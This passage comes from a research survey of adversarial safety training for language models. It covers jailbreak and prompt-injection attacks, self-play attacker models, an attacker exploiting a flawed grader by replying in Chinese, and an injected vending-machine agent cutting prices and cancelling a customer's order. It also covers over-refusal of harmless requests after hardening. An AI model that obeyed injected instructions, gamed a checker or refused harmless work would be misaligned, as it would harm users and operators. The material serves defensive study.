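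The inpainting result still has value. The attack broke every earlier defence in the comparison at least three times out of four, including MixAT with GCG, which had a worst-case rate of only 15% on Llama in *MIXAT*'s own tests without inpainting. A worst-case rate that left out such an effective attack would be misleading. DAT also protected the models on a different set of requests from the one used in training. It remains uncertain whether DAT protects against other natural rewordings, which it was developed to do.

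PAIR is the closest thing to an independent test of rewording in these results, and MixAT with GCG did about as well as DAT against it. Hu and colleagues motivate DAT with the failures of safety training on past-tense and translated requests, but their experiments include neither. Testing DAT on both would show much more clearly whether sampling from a diffusion model covers those gaps. Testing it against PAP, MixAT's preferred attack, would also help, since MixAT has already been tested against DAT's.

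### How far models share the same weaknesses

DAT's argument assumes that many jailbreaks work because of patterns in human language that most models learn from similar data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* offers a way to check this. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, the researchers used three models that differed only in their random seed. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They then sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model and compared how often each prompt got past the model's refusals.

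Two copies of the same pretrained model, safety-trained on the same examples in a different order, had almost the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and to 0.779 when the pretraining data also differed. Because repeating pretraining on the same data lowered the correlation almost as much as changing the data too, much of the difference between models' weaknesses comes from chance in pretraining. The same jailbreak template, out of 91, was the most effective on both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs.

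This makes the distinction between data-specific and model-specific prompts less clear, because ordinary readable jailbreaks are partly specific to one training run. But the strongest prompts transferred well. The 10% that most often broke one model succeeded about 93% as often against a model from another run, and about 92% as often when the training data also differed. DAT keeps only the most effective 16 of 1,000 prompts, so it may well select prompts that work across models. The comparison with DAT is indirect, because the models tested were small and had no adversarial training, and none of the prompts came from a diffusion model.

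The results also support choosing training prompts by testing them on the model being protected, as DAT does. DAT chooses its prompts only once, using the original model. Its embedding attacks continue throughout training, but they start from the same prompts even after the model has learned to refuse them. *MIXAT* found that training on attacks prepared in advance protects a model much less than training on fresh ones, which suggests that sampling new prompts during training could reduce DAT's remaining 36% on Llama.

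## Keeping the hardened model useful

A model can resist every attack by refusing every request, so adversarial training needs a safeguard that keeps the model useful. With the usual safeguards, hardened open models answer exam questions about as well as before, but many refuse half or more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. Narrow training data probably causes much of this over-refusal. Several remedies reduce it, but none has eliminated it.

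### Over-refusal and lost capability

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. A model has lost capability if it tries to answer and does worse than before. For a harmless request x, the two combine as

$$P(\text{good answer} \mid x) = P(\text{model answers} \mid x)\; \times\; P(\text{answer is good} \mid \text{model answers},\, x)$$

If a model answered 40% of harmless requests and 90% of those answers were good (the numbers are invented), users would get a good answer to 36% of their harmless requests. A test that measured only the quality of the answers would give the model 90%.

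Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU mostly measure the second factor. Two other tests measure the first. XSTest has 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and Harmless, a set of 40 requests by Xhonneux and colleagues, has everyday tasks phrased as commands, like the harmful requests in HarmBench. MT-Bench, which rates conversation, reflects both factors. *MIXAT* reports all four, with MT-Bench scaled to 100:

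| Model and training | MMLU | XSTest answered | Harmless answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, none | 56.2% | 98.8% | 100% | 61.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 56.1% | 33.6% | 30% | 50.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 54.8% | 50.8% | 97.5% | 55.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 55.8% | 74.0% | 97.5% | 54.3 |
| Llama3-8B, none | 60.8% | 98.0% | 100% | 73.3 |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 58.0% | 48.4% | 65% | 65.7 |
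| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 59.1% | 40.0% | 85% | 55.6 |

MMLU scores fell by less than 3 points in every case, while XSTest scores fell by about 25 to 65 points. Larger models show the same pattern. After MixAT, Qwen2.5-32B lost 0.4 points on MMLU, but the share of XSTest prompts it answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%.

The lower MT-Bench scores evidently reflect worse conversational answers as well as more refusals. Llama3-8B trained only on paraphrases still answered every Harmless request and 84.4% of XSTest, yet its MT-Bench score fell to 58.6.

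The XSTest figures vary with the random seed and between papers. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr that differed only in their seed answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the requests. Hu and colleagues tested the released Llama3-8B model trained with MixAT and GCG, and it answered 45.6%, close to the 47.6% in *MIXAT*. But they report 66.0% for the undefended model, compared with 98.0% in *MIXAT*. The same hardening therefore lowers the score by about 20 points in one paper and 50 in the other. The two groups must prompt the models or score the replies differently, so XSTest results are only comparable within a paper.

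### Testing without the chat template

A chat template is a set of fixed markers that show an assistant where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that researchers had been testing safety with the template and capability without it. This is unrealistic, because chat services use the template for every message. It also hides over-refusal, since a model can learn to refuse heavily with the template while behaving normally without it. The usual method for scoring ARC, a set of science questions, compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so the model has no opportunity to refuse.

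The original models refused none of the 5,700 MMLU questions they were given with the chat template on. R2D2 refused 308 (5.4%) and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 (3.8%), while the other CAT models each refused 20 or fewer.

*MIXAT* reports that on the same kind of test, R2D2 and the undefended Zephyr score almost the same on MMLU without the chat template, at 56.1% and 56.2%. With it, R2D2 scores 47.8% and Zephyr 55.6%. If R2D2 refuses only about one question in twenty, refusals can't explain the whole gap, so it probably also answers less accurately in chat format.

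Using the chat template makes capability tests more realistic, but they still don't measure over-refusal, because few of their questions resemble harmful requests. With the template, Llama3-8B scored 59.3% on MMLU after MixAT, slightly more than the undefended model's 57.6%, even though it refused 60% of XSTest prompts.

### Learning the grammar of harmful requests

The harmful requests in common training sets are mostly commands that begin with phrases such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". A model can fit this data by learning to refuse commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" as well as a request for bomb-making instructions. When they began the requests with "Could you please", it answered both.

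They then tested each half of this failure on 40 requests. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the Harmless set. On politely worded versions of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 12.5%, compared with 52.5% for the undefended Zephyr. The automatic judge missed some harmful answers, so the true attack success rates may be higher. Still, polite wording usually didn't get around R2D2's training, and the grammatical shortcut seems to have harmed the model's usefulness more than its safety.

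CAT used the same collection of harmful requests, and its effect varied between models. The CAT version of Zephyr answered nearly all of the Harmless set and none of the polite harmful requests, but Phi-3-mini and Llama3-8B each answered only 65% of Harmless after CAT. With MixAT, Llama3-8B answered 85%, perhaps because paraphrased requests make grammar a less reliable sign of harm. The MixAT version did worse than the CAT version on XSTest, so it may rely more on dangerous-sounding words.

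### What the retain loss should preserve

CAT's retain loss preserves helpfulness by training the model on answers to ordinary requests, but the model did not generate those answers itself. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that this training may change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

A KL penalty compares the model's predictions with those of the original model rather than with the answers in a dataset. Suppose the original model would begin an answer with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Here" 30% of the time, and the answer in the dataset begins with "Here". The ordinary retain loss for that word starts at −log 0.3, or about 1.2, and pushes the model towards "Here" even if adversarial training has done no damage. The KL penalty starts at zero and grows only if the model moves away from its original 70–30 split.

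The latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues can use either an ordinary loss or a KL penalty. *MIXAT* compares the two on Zephyr. The model trained with the ordinary loss scores 22.9% on MMLU, which is worse than guessing, and 38.4% on XSTest. The model trained with the KL penalty scores 55.4% and 93.2%, largely because training hardly changed its safety. Its worst-case attack success rate is 97.5%, compared with 52.5% for the ordinary loss.

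Results on two other models favour the KL penalty more clearly:

| Model and training | XSTest answered | MT-Bench | ARC-Easy | Worst-case attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 48.4% | 65.7 | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| Llama3-8B, latent attack with KL | 84.4% | 72.2 | 57.9% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 52.4% | 71.8 | 84.9% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, latent attack with KL | 78.8% | 82.6 | 81.8% | 75% |

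Latent training with the KL penalty produced models that were more willing to help, better at conversation and harder to break than CAT did. The two methods also used different attacks, so these gains can't all be credited to the penalty. However, Llama3-8B's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, fell by 21 points from the undefended model's 79.1%, possibly because a penalty on ordinary conversations preserves chat ability but doesn't prevent changes elsewhere. That would be the reverse of the failure hidden by the missing chat template.

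Hu and colleagues added a KL penalty to both CAT and DAT after finding in early experiments that it improved the balance. Their CAT version of Llama3-8B scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 63.8% for the original model, but its XSTest compliance fell from 66.0% to 46.4%. Ordinary conversations seldom resemble harmful requests, so the model learns little from either kind of retain loss about where to stop refusing.

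An obvious remedy is to include borderline requests in the ordinary data. A version of Llama3-8B with circuit breakers answered 67.2% of XSTest, slightly more than the undefended model, but its training data had included XSTest, so, as Hu and colleagues point out, the score measures how well the model learned those examples. A fair test would use separate collections of borderline requests for training and testing.

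CAPO relies on its reference model instead of a retain loss. With the chat template on, the CAPO version of Phi-3-mini refused 2 of the 5,700 MMLU questions and that of Gemma 2B refused none, compared with 20 and 5 for the CAT versions. Phi-3-mini also refused fewer Harmless requests after CAPO. The reference term therefore seems to limit over-refusal at least as well as ordinary data does on these two small models, but Xhonneux and colleagues didn't test either on XSTest.

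### Correcting over-refusal after training

Over-refusal also shows up in a model's hidden layers. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama3-8B's activations on harmful, harmless and borderline requests. Before adversarial training, the borderline requests lay close to the harmless ones, but afterwards they lay between the harmless and harmful groups. A linear classifier could still tell borderline requests from harmless ones nearly 90% of the time, which suggested a way to move them back towards the harmless group.

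LATPC starts with a variant of the refusal-feature training by Yu and colleagues. It subtracts part of the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, rather than all of it, and only in the 30% of dimensions where that difference is most consistent. The model learns to refuse harmful requests under this attack.

The correction happens later, each time someone uses the model. At each layer, a classifier with weights w and offset b estimates the probability that a request is borderline. If the probability exceeds a small threshold p₀, LATPC changes the activation h to

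$$h' = h + \delta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(p_0) - w \cdot h - b}{\|w\|}$$

This is the smallest shift that brings the probability down to p₀. For example, suppose p₀ is 1%, the length of w is 2, and the classifier's score w·h + b is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. The score has to fall by 7.6, to −4.6, so the activation moves by 7.6/2 = 3.8 in the direction opposite to w.

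Yi and colleagues measured over-refusal on 130 borderline requests and tested the defence with an attack that combines a handwritten template with a random search:

| Model | Over-refusal, undefended | Over-refusal, training only | Over-refusal, with calibration | Attack success, training only | Attack success, with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% | 67.9% | 13.8% |
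| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% | 10.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% | 0% | 0% |

Calibration reduced refusals in all three models, but they still refused two to four times as many requests as the undefended versions. It also changed how two of them responded to attacks. The classifier learns only to separate borderline requests from plainly harmless ones, so it can also react to truly harmful requests and make those look harmless. That would explain why attacks succeeded more often on Mistral, but not the large improvement on Llama, which the paper doesn't clearly explain.

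The evidence that LATPC over-refuses less than earlier methods is weak. In the paper's main results, its over-refusal rate on Llama3-8B is 26.2%, compared with 29.2% for refusal-feature training, a difference of four requests. Yi and colleagues (2026) repeat these figures in the abstract of the journal version. However, the breakdown in the table above gives LATPC a rate of 36.2%, which would make it worse than refusal-feature training. On Gemma, LATPC was worse, at 33.1% compared with 23.8%. The borderline requests used to train the classifier also came from OR-Bench, like the test requests, so the correction may work less well on other wordings.

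### Scaling the adapters

Developers can also adjust the balance without any further training if they have stored the hardening in LoRA adapters. The original weights W₀ remain available, so *MIXAT* multiplies the adapter by a constant λ:

$$W = W_0 + \lambda AB$$

At λ = 0 the model is the original, and at λ = 1 it is fully hardened. Values between 0 and 1 apply part of the change from hardening, and values above 1 apply more than all of it.

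*MIXAT* reports results on Zephyr for λ from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25. Attack success fell as λ rose, and it fell faster for MixAT than for CAT. When λ was below 1, usefulness changed little, and some scores rose slightly. Above 1, the models lost much of their usefulness because they refused too many harmless requests. For MixAT, values between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

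Scaling the adapter by a factor λ is the easiest remedy to try, since a developer can produce a range of models from one training run, though each model still needs its own attack tests. Scaling also can't separate good changes from bad ones. If the adapter has learned to refuse requests for bedtime stories as well as requests for bomb-making instructions, a smaller λ weakens both kinds of refusal.

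### The trade-off curves

The simplest picture of the trade-off is a single curve on which usefulness falls as robustness rises. Latent training on Llama3-8B fits this picture. The released version had a worst-case attack success rate of 40% and answered 63.6% of XSTest prompts, while the version retrained for *MIXAT* had a success rate of 67.5% and answered 84.4%. The settings of CAPO on Gemma show a similar pattern, and the most robust versions are too damaged to answer exam questions.

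MixAT's results are much less orderly. These are for Zephyr, with different shares of paraphrased requests among the training attacks:

| Training | XSTest answered | Plain harmful requests answered | Worst-case attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 85% | 100% |
| No paraphrases (short CAT run) | 45.6% | 0% | 75% |
| MixAT, 30% paraphrases | 41.2% | 2.5% | 10% |
| MixAT, 50% | 74.0% | 0% | 15% |
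| MixAT, 60% | 45.6% | 0% | 5% |
| MixAT, 80% | 86.4% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| MixAT, 100% | 93.6% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Paraphrases without embedding attack | 94.0% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

A model trained entirely on attacked paraphrases was almost as likely to help as the original and about as robust as one trained on the standard 50% mix. It had never trained on the plain commands that make up the harmful dataset, so it may have learned a weaker tendency to refuse short requests with dangerous-sounding words. However, it also answered three of the 40 plain harmful requests.

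A single run per setting can't establish this, because changing the random seed alone moved the XSTest score by 26 points. The three runs that differed only in seed all had a worst-case rate of 12.5%, so models with very different levels of over-refusal were equally robust on this small test. A developer could train several copies and keep the most helpful one.

Hu and colleagues plotted robustness against XSTest compliance for Llama3-8B by varying the weight of the KL penalty and the number of attack steps. At every level of compliance, DAT resisted the inpainting attack better than CAT or MixAT with GCG. Even when DAT was nearly as compliant as the undefended model, it was about as robust as the earlier methods. The choice of attack again favours DAT, so their experiment with more prompts per behaviour is more useful. In that experiment, better coverage of harmful prompts lowered the success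 of inpainting while XSTest compliance stayed around 40%, so the model became safer without refusing more.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Some conflict between safety and usefulness is unavoidable. A nurse and a murderer could ask how a poison works in identical words, and the model would have to treat them alike. This ambiguity doesn't explain why a model would refuse a harmless request, such as telling a story.

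CAT's attack doesn't require this kind of over-refusal either, because its shifts are too small to turn a question about killing a person into one about killing a Linux process. A model could refuse every shifted version of the first question and still answer every shifted version of the second. When it refuses both, the cause must be how it generalises from its training data. This argument doesn't apply to DAT, which puts no practical limit on the shifts.

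The training data does little to help with this. In both CAT and MixAT, the harmful requests are mostly commands and the safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that." A model can easily overuse a refusal that fits every harmful request. Refusals written by people caused problems in the *Index SLM Technical Report*, which also suggests that the form of the refusal matters. None of the experiments described here changed only the refusal, so how much it contributes to the problem is unknown.

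Refusal training can also cause over-refusal when no attack is used in training. In tests by Yi and colleagues, it raised Mistral-7B's over-refusal rate from 22.5% to 49.2%, compared with 45.7% for refusal-feature training. On Llama3-8B, refusal training raised the rate from 10.0% to only 18.6%, compared with 29.2% for refusal-feature training. The effect of the attack search on over-refusal evidently varies a lot between models.

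OpenAI reports a much better outcome for GPT-5.6, which it trained against an attacking model. *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement of that attacker, reports that robustness improved significantly and all normal capabilities remained unaffected. OpenAI tested general capabilities and over-refusal using tasks it designed for the purpose, but the announcement gives no figures for either.

Even if GPT-5.6 lost no usefulness, the result may not carry over to jailbreaks, because the announcement concerns prompt injection, where the safe response is also the useful one. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe rewarding the defending models both for resisting the attack and for completing their original task, so a model that always refuses loses reward. SecPO, which also trains against prompt injection, preserved usefulness. Refusing is often the correct response to a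 jailbreak, so the model also has to learn when not to refuse.

Training can still reward that distinction. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a system in which the attacker starts from both harmless and harmful prompts, and the reward model scores both refusal and harm. This lets the attacker search for harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses as well as for jailbreaks, whereas a retain loss on ordinary conversations involves no such search.

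## Reinforcement learning against an attacker that learns

Most attacks used in adversarial training follow a fixed procedure, such as ten gradient steps on the embeddings. In self-play, the attacker is a language model that trains at the same time as the defender. Small open models trained this way have become harder to jailbreak, with a modest increase in training time. OpenAI used a much larger version to protect GPT-5.6 from prompt injection and measured large gains, but its tests show no similar gain against jailbreaks.

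### Why a fixed set of attacks wears out

A model that trains on a fixed set of attacks can learn to recognise those attacks without learning what makes them harmful. OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red gives this as the reason for building an attacking model. Attacks collected from human testers, prompted language models and real incidents are limited in number, and a model soon overfits to their patterns. The training signal also fades, because reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with the average, and the differences are small once nearly every answer scores well.

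An attacker trained against a fixed defender has a similar problem, because its training doesn't reward it for finding other tactics once one works. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacker trained this way with one trained through self-play, sorting about 250 attacks from each by tactic. The attacker trained against a fixed defender wrapped the request in a detailed story in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

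They summarise this variety as an effective number of tactics:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the share of attacks that use tactic i. An attacker that used four tactics equally often would have H = 2 and an effective number of 4. The result was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker with the fixed defender. In an earlier post on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), OpenAI described the same difficulty: automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

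In SEAS, Diao and colleagues trained the attacker and the target in turns over three rounds. This helps, but the target can still lag behind the attacker because it trains on attacks against its previous version. Self-play shortens each turn to a single training step.

### The game in Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues call their method Self-RedTeam. They released it in 2025 and presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. One model plays both roles under different instructions, and a round works as follows:

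1. The attacker receives a plain request, which is either harmful or harmless but similar in form to a harmful one.
2. It reasons in private and rewrites the request. It disguises a harmful request, and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten request, reasons in private and answers.
4. A judge model labels the request as harmful or harmless, the answer as harmful or harmless, and the answer as a refusal or not.
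5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights using the rewards of both roles.

The defender gains one reward if its answer is harmless and loses the same amount if it is harmful. It gains another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of the total, so the game is zero-sum. If both rewards are worth 1 (an invented value), the outcomes are:

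| Request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. They also give the attacker a reason to search for requests that the defender wrongly refuses. However, the rewards favour a flat refusal over a safe and partly useful answer to a harmful request.

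Both roles also receive a smaller reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from what they send, and the attacker receives another if the judge puts its rewrite in the same category as the original request. Without this second reward, the attacker could turn every harmless request into a harmful one, and the defender would see too few harmless requests to learn when not to refuse.

Since the same weights receive opposite rewards, Liu and colleagues scale each role's results separately:

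$$\hat{A}_P = \frac{A_P - \mathrm{mean}(A_P)}{\mathrm{std}(A_P)}, \qquad P \in \{\text{attacker}, \text{defender}\}$$

Here A_P is the role's reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. If the defender is winning easily and attacks earn −1.5 on average, an attack that earns −0.5 still fails but scores above average, so training makes similar attacks more likely.

### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

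Liu and colleagues also prove a result about where the game could end. Let r(x, y) be −1 if the answer y to the prompt x is unsafe, and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The attacker and the defender play

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where π_A and π_D are their strategies. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorem is that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely.

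The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender would answer some prompt unsafely. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward at −1, so the defender's equilibrium reward can't be higher than −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything. It would therefore gain by switching, so the game was not at equilibrium.

The theorem is much weaker than a guarantee about a trained model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. It also counts as "safe" whatever the judge scores as safe, and it assumes the attacker can send any prompt. The proof also treats the answer to each prompt as fixed. If the model samples its answers, the same argument shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0, and a model could reach that average by mixing harmful answers with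 good ones.

With the training rewards in the table above, a harmful answer to a request that the judge labels harmless scores 0, and the theorem would count that score as safe. To rule this out, the reward for harmlessness has to be larger than the reward for correct refusals.

A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem. To exclude it, Liu and colleagues treat some of the rewards as constraints, including one that forbids refusing harmless requests, and state that the theorem still applies unchanged. But the proof relies on the defender that this constraint excludes. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one, if training can produce such a model. The theorem is best read as explaining what the rewards are meant to achieve.

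### Results on Llama and Qwen

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained versions that only defended, using reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. All the trained models below also had some supervised fine-tuning. The attack columns show success rates for ready-made jailbreaks. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the last column shows the win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary instructions.

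| Model and training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 74.2% | 13.1% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fixed prompts | 50.5% | 8.4% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.3% | 38.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B, none | 67.5% | 25.9% | 92.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B, fixed prompts | 25.9% | 13.7% | 95.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, self-play | 21.4% | 14.4% | 94.9% | 21.4% |

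Self-play cut the success of both kinds of jailbreak by at least 44% without making the models refuse more XSTest requests. It preserved usefulness much better than CAT or MixAT, although those methods were tested against stronger attacks. However, the share of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks that Llama answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%.

Self-play's advantage over training on fixed prompts is less general. It is clearest on WildJailbreak, which comes from the same collection as the requests the attacker rewrote in training. On HarmBench's jailbreaks, self-play was slightly better for the largest Qwen model, slightly worse for Llama and no better for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Liu and colleagues also describe the fixed prompts as plain requests, not jailbreaks, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of an attacker that learns from the benefit of training on rewritten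 requests of any kind. A control trained on a fixed set of rewritten requests would separate the two.

The claim that self-play improves safety by up to 95% matches a result on one set of plain harmful requests, where Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies still worked fairly often. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. The attacker in the self-play game sends a single message, so training did not include gradual attacks of this kind.

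The judge could have distorted these results, because a model can learn to satisfy one judge's criteria for harm. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training one Qwen model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. When scored by the original judge, this model did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the model trained with that judge. PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming also used separate judges, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from overfitting to the judge.

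In self-play, Llama answered 85.2% of the harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks when it reasoned privately first, but only 52.8% without private reasoning. The larger Qwen model behaved almost the same either way.

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with latent adversarial training and circuit breakers. On Llama, latent training cut the success rate of HarmBench jailbreaks to 2.3%, compared with 13.8% for self-play in the same test, but the model answered only 0.4% of XSTest prompts. *MIXAT* reported much milder over-refusal with latent training, so the settings probably explain part of the over-refusal here. Circuit breakers gave Llama about the same balance between robustness and over-refusal as self-play but had almost no effect on Qwen, whereas self-play worked on both model families with the same settings.

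### What the extra player costs

With an attacker in the game, the model has to write more text during training. The attacker rewrites half of the prompts, which increases the number of training samples by half, and Liu and colleagues report that training takes 44% to 48% longer. Supervised fine-tuning changes the comparison:

| Training | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 1 h 51 min | 1 h 33 min |
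| Self-play | 2 h 43 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Fixed prompts with fine-tuning | 3 h 35 min | 2 h 35 min |
| Self-play with fine-tuning | 3 h 33 min | 2 h 59 min |

With fine-tuning included, self-play takes no longer than fixed-prompt training on Llama and about 15% longer on Qwen. Liu and colleagues emphasise the Llama result, but fine-tuning added 105 minutes to the fixed-prompt run on Llama and only 50 minutes to the self-play run, and they don't explain the difference. The Qwen figure is probably more reliable. Either way, self-play takes little compute, with the complete Llama run using about 14 GPU-hours on H200s. Using one model for both roles also saves the memory a second model would need.

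The fine-tuning runs alongside the game and uses 30,000 harmless prompts with answers written by the original model. Without it, self-play lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on ordinary instructions from 36.9% to 21.0%. With it, the win rate was 38.1%, but WildJailbreak attacks succeeded more often (37.2%, compared with 27.2% without fine-tuning). Even with fine-tuning, the model followed exact instructions about format and length less reliably than before (74.3% of prompts, down from 80.4%).

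### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies self-play on a far larger scale and mainly to prompt injection. OpenAI's defence against injection relies on the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text a model reads. System messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and the output of tools such as a web search. When instructions conflict, the model should obey the higher-ranked source. In a direct injection, someone in the chat tries to override the system or developer message. In an indirect injection, the conflicting instruction arrives in an email, file or web page the model reads while working.

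A round of training has these steps:

1. Choose an ordinary task, such as browsing or coding, and one defender from a group of models.
2. Give the attacker a goal and one place where it may write, such as the body of an email.
3. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender, look at the results and revise before submitting a final attack.
4. Check that the attack is valid, using programs and language models. An invalid attack earns nothing.
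5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
6. Update the attacker and the defender with reinforcement learning.

In simplified form, the rewards for an indirect injection are

$$R_{\text{attacker}} = v\,a, \qquad R_{\text{defender}} = (1-a)\,t$$

where v is 1 if the attack is valid, a is 1 if it achieves its goal and t is 1 if the defender completes its original task. Suppose the task is to summarise some emails and the attack tries to make the defender send private data to a stranger. A defender that ignores the attack and writes the summary earns 1. A defender that stops working earns 0, and so does the attacker, so this game isn't zero-sum and the theorem behind Self-RedTeam doesn't apply to it.

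The validity checks matter because an attacker trained to win will exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer's rule bans special symbols, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese because the automatic checker counts such a reply as a violation. Training on many such cases would teach the defender about the checker's faults rather than about real attacks. The limits on where the attacker may write also help keep the attacks realistic, since a real attacker might control part of a web page but not the search tool that returns it.

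In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often ended up repeating a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

OpenAI tested the main parts of the design on smaller models and direct injections. Letting the attacker revise its drafts produced more successful attacks than the same number of independent attempts. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could revise its drafts. This result is better evidence for self-play than the comparison in Self-RedTeam, because the learning and fixed attackers both produced new attacks.

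Another experiment tested whether self-play was cycling, with the attacker returning to earlier attacks as the defender forgot them. OpenAI saved copies of both models during training and matched the attackers against the defenders. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so on this task at least, the attacker was building on what it had learned. When only the attacker was trained, it did better against the defender it had trained with and worse against others.

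OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that the public can't use it to write attacks. Self-RedTeam lacks this separation because the weights that answer users also learned to write attacks.

### Tests against people and live systems

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own recreation of a 2025 contest in which people had tried to inject instructions into AI agents. The goals and settings differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

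Practice explains part of this gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could try drafts on the target. OpenAI also notes that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce.

GPT-Red also succeeded against a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. In another test, which consisted of ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 did similarly well on the easy tasks, but GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled.

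### Using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play against defenders that did not include GPT-5.6, then used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. OpenAI had also used weaker attackers this way for earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

The paper doesn't make clear whether GPT-Red searched for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 as that model changed. If the attacks came from older defenders, this stage was closer to training on a very large collection of stored attacks than to adversarial training in the strict sense. Evidence from smaller models is mixed on how well training on stored attacks works.

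OpenAI describes GPT-5.6's gains with several headline figures. Sol, the largest model in the family, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or about one in 2,000. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI doesn't name the earlier model or give the two rates. Other results vary widely:

| Test | Earlier model's failures | GPT-5.6's failures |
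|---|---|---|
| Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 94.8% (GPT-5.1) | 4.1% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest copy | not stated for this measure | below 4% |
| Strong attacks and settings kept out of training | not stated | between 11% and 50% |
| Injections through search and function calls | 30.3% (GPT-5.4) | 9.0% |

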